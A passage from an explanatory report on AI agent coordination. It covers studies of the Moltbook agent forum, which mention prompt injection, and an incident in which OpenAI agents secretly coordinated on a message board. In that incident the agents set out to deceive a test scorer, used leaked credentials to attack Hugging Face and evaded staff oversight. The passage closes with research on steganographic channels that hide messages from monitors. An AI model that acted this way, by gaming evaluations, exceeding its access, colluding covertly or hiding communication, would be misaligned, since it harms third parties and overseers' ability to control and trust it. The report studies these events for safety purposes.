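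The site looked like the discussion forum Reddit, with topic communities, upvotes and comment threads. On 29 January an account announced that "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain" and named its followers Crustafarians. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the religion's community by 5 February. They also found a post titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", but such posts were rare. By their keyword count, 646 posts were against humans and 13,644 in favour.

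### Who wrote the posts?

People could post on Moltbook without any agent choosing the words. Li recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners. The news site 404 Media reported that the same security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

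An agent may also write a post because its owner ordered it to. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the instructions that configure each agent. In *Moltbook* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten looked for prompts that owners or agents had revealed and found only four, mostly variations on "go viral" or "be crazy". He argues that a religion founded under such a vague prompt would be moderately interesting, whereas one founded under the prompt "start a religion" would only show that the agent follows orders. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept". Alexander doubts this but admits he has no conclusive evidence.

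### Timing as a clue to authorship

Li tried to identify human influence from the times at which accounts posted. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should do so at regular intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. For every account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between them:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

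Suppose one account posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Another account posts after gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is 5.8, so the coefficient is 1.44. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by humans.

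Of the 55,932 accounts in the data, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous by this measure, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li then searched for the first post on each of six viral themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach took the site offline at the start of February.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share of content | Li's verdict |
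|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Manifestos against humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

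Li stresses that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the accounts that posted first had a timing score, and few accounts looked autonomous. Four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first account to use a keyword also may not have started the trend. For example, the earliest "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

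#### The effect of the shutdown

The shutdown, which Li says lasted 44 hours, may have made autonomous agents look human. Suppose an agent's record has nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours. The average gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the coefficient of variation is 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. Even an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the study's fourteen days, except during the shutdown, would score 1.02.

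Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If it stayed in, the method would have misclassified every agent that kept a perfect four-hour schedule on both sides of it. (The exact times in the paper are 68 hours apart, which would make the problem worse.)

Other features of the site can produce irregular timing without a person. Using archived copies of the instructions, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the heartbeat changed from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and forty 30-minute gaps would score 1.17. Agents could also decide at each heartbeat whether to post. An agent with a 50% chance of posting at each heartbeat would score about 0.7, too high to count as autonomous.

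Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be human-run or autonomous to check the method against. Promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's X account had no detectable relationship with timing. Li takes this to mean that the three measure different aspects of human influence. That may be right, but it leaves the shutdown as the main support for the method.

When the site came back, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-run accounts returned first. But any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has a very long gap in its record, so it would look irregular whether a human or an agent ran it. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes the opposite, that agents on a heartbeat resumed before human operators did.

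Irregular timing can also come from a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study as irregular, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person. Their calculation includes comments, which Li left out, but it shows that an account can be irregular without a person controlling its timing. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either, since an owner can tell an agent to promote a coin at every heartbeat.

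Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. This pattern could also mean that many agents stopped when their owners switched off their computers. The security breach and the hoaxes are good evidence that people wrote some of the famous posts, but 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of accounts people controlled.

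### Coordination by script

The evidence of joint control is much stronger for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up 32% of those Li had collected by that date. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median of 12 seconds between them. Their comments came about 12 minutes after a post on average, so independent accounts would rarely have commented so close together.

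Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. However, their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which fits either several operators or a varied set of prompts. In either case, none of the accounts needed to read what the others wrote. They resemble the two invoice agents whose operator assigned the odd and even numbers in advance.

Three of the same names appear on the site's four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. EnronEnjoyer's "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" had a score of 719,000, although the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. Another account had published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. So the scores of these calls to liberation are not evidence that hundreds of thousands of agents agreed with them.

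Researchers disagree about how common such operations were. Zhang and colleagues found signs of shared control, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues say there were no bot farms, because almost every linked X account was linked to only one agent. But a person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description.

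Simultaneous activity alone is poor evidence of coordination, because agents that all check the same feed will react to a new post at about the same time. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) define a coordination episode as several agents acting on the same post within a short time. They found that 98% of episodes lasted less than a day and that posts with episodes received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without them. Much of that difference results from the definition, which selects posts with many early reactions. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that their labels do not establish coordination.

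### Did the agents respond to one another?

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, tested whether comments were related to the posts they appeared under. They counted the words that each comment shared with its post, ignoring common words such as "the", and subtracted the comment's average overlap with ten random posts. A comment such as "This is what unity looks like!" could appear under almost any post. In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post.

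A comment can be relevant without repeating any of the post's words, so the researchers also compared the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Of the comments that shared no words with their post, 29% were still meaningfully closer to that post than to random posts. The rest were generic by both measures.

Only 5% of comments on the site replied to another comment. Agents engaged more in these replies, 27% of which had no words in common with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments made directly on posts. Longer comments were also more specific.

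Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 62.8% of posts in two months of data were commands to create cryptocurrency tokens, written for a program to read and not as conversation. Among the remaining posts, 61% received a comment. Comments were closer in meaning to the posts they replied to than to random posts (similarity scores of 0.182 and 0.117). Ayan concludes that the agents read and reacted to posts but rarely followed up, a pattern he calls "drive-by relevance".

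The comparison with random posts may exaggerate how closely the agents read the posts they comment on. A comment in a cryptocurrency forum will resemble a post in that forum more than it resembles a random post from the whole site, even if the agent that wrote it never read the post. Drawing the random posts from the same community would be a stricter test.

Commenting between agents was rarely mutual. When one agent comments on something another wrote, researchers call the link reciprocal if the second agent also comments on something the first wrote. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 19.7% of links were reciprocal in the first three and a half days. Later studies covering longer periods found between 1% and 4%. On Twitter, about 22% of follower relationships were mutual, although following someone is easier than writing a comment. Ayan suggests that the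 token posts partly explain the low reciprocity, but after removing them he still found only 2.7%.

The checklist is another possible explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own posts, and that the checklist had no step for checking replies until about 1 March, when a new version made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority. Over the next few days, the share of threads in which the author took part hardly changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

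The same new version included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and posts per day fell by 48%. This drop is a sign of positive listening to the site's operators, not to other agents. The evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, though, and the operators changed several instructions at once.

Some evidence suggests that agents also influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile early comments made later ones in the same thread more hostile. But a divisive topic could provoke both the early and the late hostility. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to show agents the same thread with and without the early comments, as Zhu did with the coordinator's advice.

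### Did posts change what agents did elsewhere?

Alexander proposes judging what happens on Moltbook by its causes and effects outside the site. If an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency website, the test is whether it is really working on one and whether it avoids such jobs when it next has a choice. If a religion on Moltbook forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether its followers stop using them in their ordinary work that day.

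By this test, it doesn't matter much whether an agent is playing a role. Alexander imagines someone playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. If he plays the part so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the local bank and overthrows the mayor, he has become a warlord for practical purposes.

After the first weekend, Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". Agents kept starting projects and abandoning them, usually after no more than one or two others had offered to help. One agent thanked another for a better way of working and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software design. Alexander thinks it made this up, since the agents on Moltbook had existed for only a few weeks and none could think about a problem for that long.

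The planned strike was a good opportunity to apply the test. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed that agents switch from commercial models to open-source ones for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March, and two others offered to join. Nobody seems to have published evidence that the strike took place. The new checklist better explains the drop in posts around that date, and strikers could have kept posting using open-source models. The AI companies' records could show which agents stopped using their models that day.

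Alexander did find a few possible effects. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done the work and collected the money. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, constantly brought up a distinction between sincerity and showing off that it had picked up from AI-Noon, an agent that reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times. Alexander suspects that a messaging app made by Eudaemon_0's owner kept AI-Noon's messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt. This would be a clear case of positive listening, but the only visible effect was on what Eudaemon_0 wrote.

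The commands to create tokens had much more obvious effects outside Moltbook. A separate service read them and credited tokens to the accounts that had posted them. No other agent had to read the posts for this to work, so it involved no coordination between agents.

### Risks that the hoaxes obscured

Moltbook still posed risks after the viral screenshots were debunked. Some of the alarm about secret communication came from Eudaemon_0's campaign for encrypted messaging between agents. The agent's owner had built the app it recommended, so the campaign may have been advertising. But the app existed, and the studies above used public posts, so they would miss any collusion in private channels of this kind. That is a reason to monitor such channels, though not evidence that agents were colluding in them.

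Many agents also had access to their owners' accounts while reading text from strangers. The security breach exposed about 1.5 million keys that could be used to control agents on the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook. Some posts contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take over any agent that reads them. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did anything harmful on its owner's computer. However, one person who hijacks many agents can do damage even if the agents never coordinate.

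Moltbook stayed active after the initial excitement faded, and it attracted interest from Meta. Comments peaked on 5 February, and by early March, 93% of the agents with at least five posts or comments had become inactive. But the number of posts kept growing, from the 2.4 million that the site reported in late March to the more than 4 million that *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026; revised in October) analyses.

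The early failures are also a poor guide to what newer agents could do. Alexander blamed them partly on the models' short time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was about four hours on a set of programming tasks. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks. An agent that can complete longer tasks has a better chance of carrying out a plan it announces.

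## What shows that OpenAI's agents coordinated in July 2026?

Less than six months after Moltbook opened, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents planned together on a message board, and many acted on what they read there. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. Between 8 and 13 July 2026 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

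*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could study, and it could remove non-public information from their report.

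### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

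On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. So they set out to deceive the scorer. Some looked for clues about it on Hugging Face, and this search grew into the attack.

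The agents were wrong to think the scorer made that check. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI had approved neither the board nor the cheating, so if the agents were coordinating, they were also colluding.

### Did the messages guide what the agents did?

Authorship is much less doubtful here than on Moltbook. The investigators had an AI model trace 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action that posted 93 of them and a likely author for six more.

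One exchange closely resembles the invoice example, in which B skips files because of A's message. A second agent with PHASEONE10841's task arrived on 9 July with a much larger compute budget, and PHASEONE10841 sent it notes. After reading them, the second agent reasoned that it did not need to check a piece of code because PHASEONE10841 had already inspected it.

The newcomer became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents had received work that traced back to this organiser. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. Agents may also not have carried out the work they received, and Wijk and colleagues don't report how often they did so overall.

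Some requests can be traced to results. PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. An agent called 38148c took up the search and found working credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. It reasoned that it had to report at once to another agent, MARB051, which had probably given it the job, and it posted the credentials for everyone.

Other agents used information from the board. In its technical report, OpenAI describes one that used a credential posted there to read ten protected rows of a dataset on Hugging Face. Since nobody could guess such a credential, this is about as direct as evidence of listening can be without an experiment. It resembles Zhu's tasks in which only the coordinator's message contained the location that the executor needed.

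A message could also stop an agent from acting. One agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the others for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The first agent reasoned "Clear VETO, do not email" and apparently dropped the idea. Both were probably copies of the same model, but their similarity doesn't explain the outcome, because the first agent had not ruled out the email by itself.

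#### The turn to Hugging Face

Early on 11 July, the agent 38148c found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. MARB051 read the post, judged it more important than its current project and switched. Hundreds of others soon did the same. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined, some only briefly.

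Hundreds of agents that had been working on other projects turned to Hugging Face within hours of one post. A shared habit doesn't explain that timing, although copies of one model were capable of having the idea independently. On 13 May, an agent in an earlier training run failed to find a file it needed, reasoned that the file might have come from Hugging Face, and tried to get it with a login token that someone had left public.

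A comparison group would make this evidence stronger. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators can't say how many agents with impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face without ever seeing it. Nor could they restart an agent just before it read the post and give it neutral text instead, as Zhu did. An internal research model had powered about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. (GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public, powered the rest.)

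As a substitute, the investigators had an AI model rate how much each message changed what its reader did, from 1 to 5. They squared the ratings before adding them up, so one reader who changed course completely counted as much as 25 who hardly reacted. A small share of the messages accounted for much of the total. The ratings are an attempt to measure positive listening on a large scale, but they rest on a model's judgement of each reader's transcript, not on an experiment.

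### Agents that risked their own task

The agents' interest in a shared aim is easiest to see where helping others put an agent's own task at risk. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally learns nothing about the scorer. Some agents therefore set up experiments that would send information about the scorer to the board after their own runs had ended. Such an experiment could make the agent fail its task, and only other agents could benefit from it. One agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping would be altruistic.

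The agents in this project also built on one another's work. Agent 49903 proposed these experiments on 9 July. The organiser read the early reports and assigned other agents to continue the work and recruit volunteers. About half a dozen agents helped prepare one volunteer's experiment, which on 11 July revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to design more precise experiments.

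By Bratman's standard, this help looks like commitment to mutual support, and it is more than talk if the helper may fail its own task. But helpers often had less to lose than it seems. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they had not earned. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

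Some agents put their own task first. Agent 49903 removed its own experiment minutes before submitting, after estimating that the small expected benefit did not justify the risk to its task. KAM1196A promised to run a different risky experiment, then wanted to wait two hours. A third agent wrote "please honor commit", and KAM1196A reasoned that it would, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

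The clearest loss came on 9 July, when one agent urged another to try something that might crash its run beyond recovery. The second agent announced the attempt, and its transcript ends right afterwards. After about ten minutes without a report from it, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. Agents were much more cautious about such attempts from then on.

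### What the recorded reasoning adds

Without an agent's reasoning, an observer could see that it read a post and then attacked Hugging Face, but not what it had intended to do before or why it switched. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
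|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the post revealed an opportunity, and only a quarter joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Agents can respond to the same news without acting together, so the 700 participants alone are better evidence that agents responded to the post than that they had a joint plan.

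Later that day, however, the agents often specialised in different parts of the attack, which they called lanes, and several took on the job of assigning others to them. OpenAI quotes an agent that asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step. Another reasoned that it needed to "respect JAN hold" and wait for a GO.

The agents' reasoning also helps to distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. Later, an agent looked at an existing mailbox, reasoned that it would use this new convention and made its own. The three mailboxes look much the same on the board, but only the third is known to be a copy.

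Some agents cited other agents' behaviour as a reason for their own. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This influence would not have been visible in the assignments or replies on the board.

Recorded reasoning, like the private plans in Shi and colleagues' games, may not show what drove a choice. It is more credible here because the agents openly discussed their plans to deceive the scorer, apparently not expecting the scorer to read their reasoning, and because their next actions in the cases above usually fit what they had written.

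### How well did they coordinate?

The agents wrote about owners, deadlines, phases and veto rules, as a well-run organisation might, but their conduct was less orderly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was holding up other agents' work through its activity on Hugging Face's servers and had "ignored our pause requests". Even the organiser noted "too many duplicate efforts".

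On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically so readers could verify who sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

In other cases the rules worked. An agent responsible for a shared file went silent after the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but the team's rule was that only one agent should write the file. The teammate looked up how others had handled a similar case, then announced that it would restore the file after a countdown unless someone vetoed the plan. No one did, so it restored the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate and held back its own changes. The two agents kept the job going by adjusting to each other.

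The agents never found a general way to get past the scorer, which was their main goal. That doesn't show that they failed to coordinate, but Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Many runs also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, so some projects may have ended before they could succeed.

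The investigators nevertheless think the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. This is convincing for the experiments that sent back information after a run had ended, because another agent had to be there to receive it. For the other results, a single agent is the wrong comparison, because 1,200 isolated agents would also have had 1,200 chances to find something. A fairer test would compare the group with the same number of agents using the same amount of computation but no board.

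Their similarity may have helped the agents coordinate. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the readers were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. An observer who discounted everything that similarity could explain might therefore discount some of the coordination too.

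### How reliable is the investigation?

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators took some time to notice some errors, including a large amount of data missing from an early chart. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators worry that it exaggerated how coordinated the agents were. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them, although they saw no sign of this.

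Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators may have missed others.

The counts are therefore less certain than the individual exchanges, where a reader can follow a message, the receiver's reasoning and its next action. But the conclusion that messages guided the agents holds whether the share that joined was 90% or 70%. The evidence is weaker on how typical the exchanges are, because an AI model picked out most of them.

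### Coordination that overseers missed

OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May. Its staff saw signs of this well before the attack but underreacted. Newspapers had made the opposite mistake in 2017, when they raised an alarm about bots that were only bargaining over hats and balls.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file, and others found such notes | No known response |
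| Late May | Some used information from the notes to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | They used a board during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run and its board, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–6 July | Their activity overloaded the service that hosted the board | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
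| 7–8 July | They created new boards | Staff had restarted the tests |
| 19–20 July | They broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The people who handled the outage in July did not understand the board's significance, although another team had seen such activity in May. Those who responded on 27 June knew about a board and let the run continue. When the tests restarted in July, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

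Early press coverage also made the cooperation sound more ordinary than it was. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI executives, described a model that had created several copies of itself to work on a challenge. Developers often want such copies to work together. The later reports describe separate runs, often with different tasks, that were not supposed to communicate.

The note of 12 May was only an unanswered request, which is weak evidence of coordination. By 26 May, however, agents had gained internet access partly by using information that others had posted. An overseer could then have shown that the messages affected what agents did by tracing one piece of that information from the post to its use.

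Counting messages would have been less informative. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

Erasing the board also failed to stop the agents from communicating, and they found another way within about two days of the rebuild. OpenAI believes the habit began when it trained models to work together through an official tool, and that the models carried it over to tasks where they had no such tool.

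No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in all the transcripts where one considered it. One agent reasoned that it had no user to notify, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and seldom seemed to hide it from people. But OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, and the alert on 27 June had not stopped the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

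## Can coordination hidden in ordinary text be detected?

OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly in July 2026, so anyone who read their message board could follow the plans. With steganography, agents can coordinate through messages that seem to be about something else. Reading the messages may not be enough to detect this, even in principle, but an overseer who can also test how the receiver responds to them has a much better chance.

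### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this problem in a 1984 paper. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden reads every letter they exchange. A letter in code would show that they have something to hide, so they need letters that look innocent to the warden but carry a hidden message for the other prisoner.

According to Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Simmons was really working on nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to make sure the other's equipment couldn't secretly send anything more. Simmons reported in a follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, that even detecting a hidden channel of this kind could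 be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

### Why reading the text may not be enough

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treats the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a letter and has to decide whether the sender hid a message in it. The warden can tell only if letters with hidden messages differ from normal letters in how often they contain particular wording.

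Suppose each progress report from an agent ends with either "done" or "finished". Innocent agents use each word half the time, while agents that hide messages use "finished" 60% of the time. An overseer reads 100 reports from each agent and flags those that wrote "finished" at least 59 times. If the word choices are independent, this rule catches about 62% of the agents that hide messages and flags about 4% of the innocent ones. With 1,000 reports and a threshold of 550, it catches more than 99% of the agents that hide messages and flags about 0.1% of the innocent ones. More text makes hidden messages easier to detect, as Anderson also points out.

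Now suppose the agents hiding messages also use each word half the time, in an order that looks random to anyone who doesn't share their secret. A rule that flags 4% of the innocent agents will then also flag 4% of the agents hiding messages, no matter how many reports the overseer reads. Recall equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Cachin measures the difference between the two kinds of text by their relative entropy, another name for KL divergence:

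D = Σ P(text, if innocent) × log₂[ P(text, if innocent) / P(text, if it hides a message) ]

For the agents that favour "finished", this is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits per report.

If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. A more intelligent reader then does no better than a simple one, because nothing in the text favours either explanation.

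#### What the proof assumes

The sender and receiver need some advantage over the warden, usually a shared secret. Otherwise a warden who knows their method could read the hidden message as easily as the receiver. Anderson showed that they don't always have to agree on a secret in advance, because sometimes the sender only needs to know the receiver's public encryption key.

The sender must also be able to imitate ordinary text exactly. Cachin's basic model assumes that everyone knows how likely each ordinary message is. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, assume only that the sender can draw as many samples of ordinary messages as it needs, but they warn that this assumption may fail in practice, for instance if a person has to supply the samples. They guarantee that no warden with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing,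 which is slightly weaker than Cachin's guarantee.

Finally, ordinary messages must vary enough to leave the sender a choice. Hopper and colleagues require every possible next piece of the message to have a probability below one half. An agent allowed to report only an invoice number and "correct" or "incorrect" can hide little if the overseer can check both.

Whether a hidden message can be detected depends on what people ordinarily send. A message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message, used once) looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden wherever people normally send them. Cachin remarks that no warden would let prisoners send random bits.

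### What language models can do

In 2024 the evidence was fairly reassuring. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) found that pairs of GPT-4 agents could get a hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time by making simple changes to ordinary text. Without tools, GPT-4 could not carry out the encryption that more advanced methods need, and it could estimate the probabilities of its own words only in toy settings. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk, but that capabilities were rising quickly.

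The researchers also gave GPT-4 inside information about a company and told it not to share any of it. At first, GPT-4 refused to give a user investment advice based on that information. When the researchers supplied knowledge that GPT-4 and the user shared but the overseer seemed to lack, GPT-4 passed the information on in disguise.

Agents may also learn to hide messages without anyone asking them to. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues in which simple hidden signals emerged because the training incentives were badly specified. If agents score better by sharing a fact but lose points when an overseer notices, training can favour messages that convey the fact covertly.

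More recent agents can develop a hidden channel without any training. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a response to a security incident in which one of four network connections was malicious. Only the sender knew which one, and the researchers told it to keep this confidential and to summarise a public report unrelated to the answer. A monitor screened each summary, and the receiver then chose a connection to block. Both agents learned whether the choice was right, and the sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked. The researchers repeated this for 60 rounds, with the malicious connection redrawn at random each time.

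The researchers ran ten games with each sender, always with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the receiver and the monitor. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the final checks. Guessing would give 25%, and a rejected summary counts as a wrong choice.

| Sender | Normal summaries | Same standard text every time | Receiver's memory of earlier rounds removed | Summaries the monitor let through |
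|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2 | 20.6 | 26.9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 80 |

The Sol result is good evidence that information passed through the wording. When the researchers replaced a summary with one the sender had written about a different connection, the receiver blocked that other connection in all 160 decisions tested. The agents started without a shared code, so their experience of earlier rounds took the place of the prisoners' shared secret. The receiver did as well with only the last 16 rounds as with all 60.

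Even a monitor that caught every added claim and every spelled-out answer would not have stopped the leak. The actual monitor approved all 320 final summaries by Sol and Terra, but the researchers judged that only 228 of them added no claims to the public report and didn't spell out the answer. From those 228 alone, the receiver identified the right connection 220 times with its memory and 63 times without it.

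The task favoured the agents because they had only four possible secrets, a shared reward and feedback after every message. In a simpler version, where the sender chose among four prepared sentences, pairs of Sol agents that stopped receiving feedback after eight rounds finished about 29 percentage points lower than pairs that kept receiving it. Agents that exchange a few messages and never learn the outcome would find it much harder to develop a code.

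Agents with tools may not need so many rounds. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall et al., 2026) reports that Claude agents could build channels that met the formal standard of undetectability, but that agents planning separately, with no prior contact, never fully agreed on such a scheme. Both findings come from very small samples.

### Looking for suspicious text

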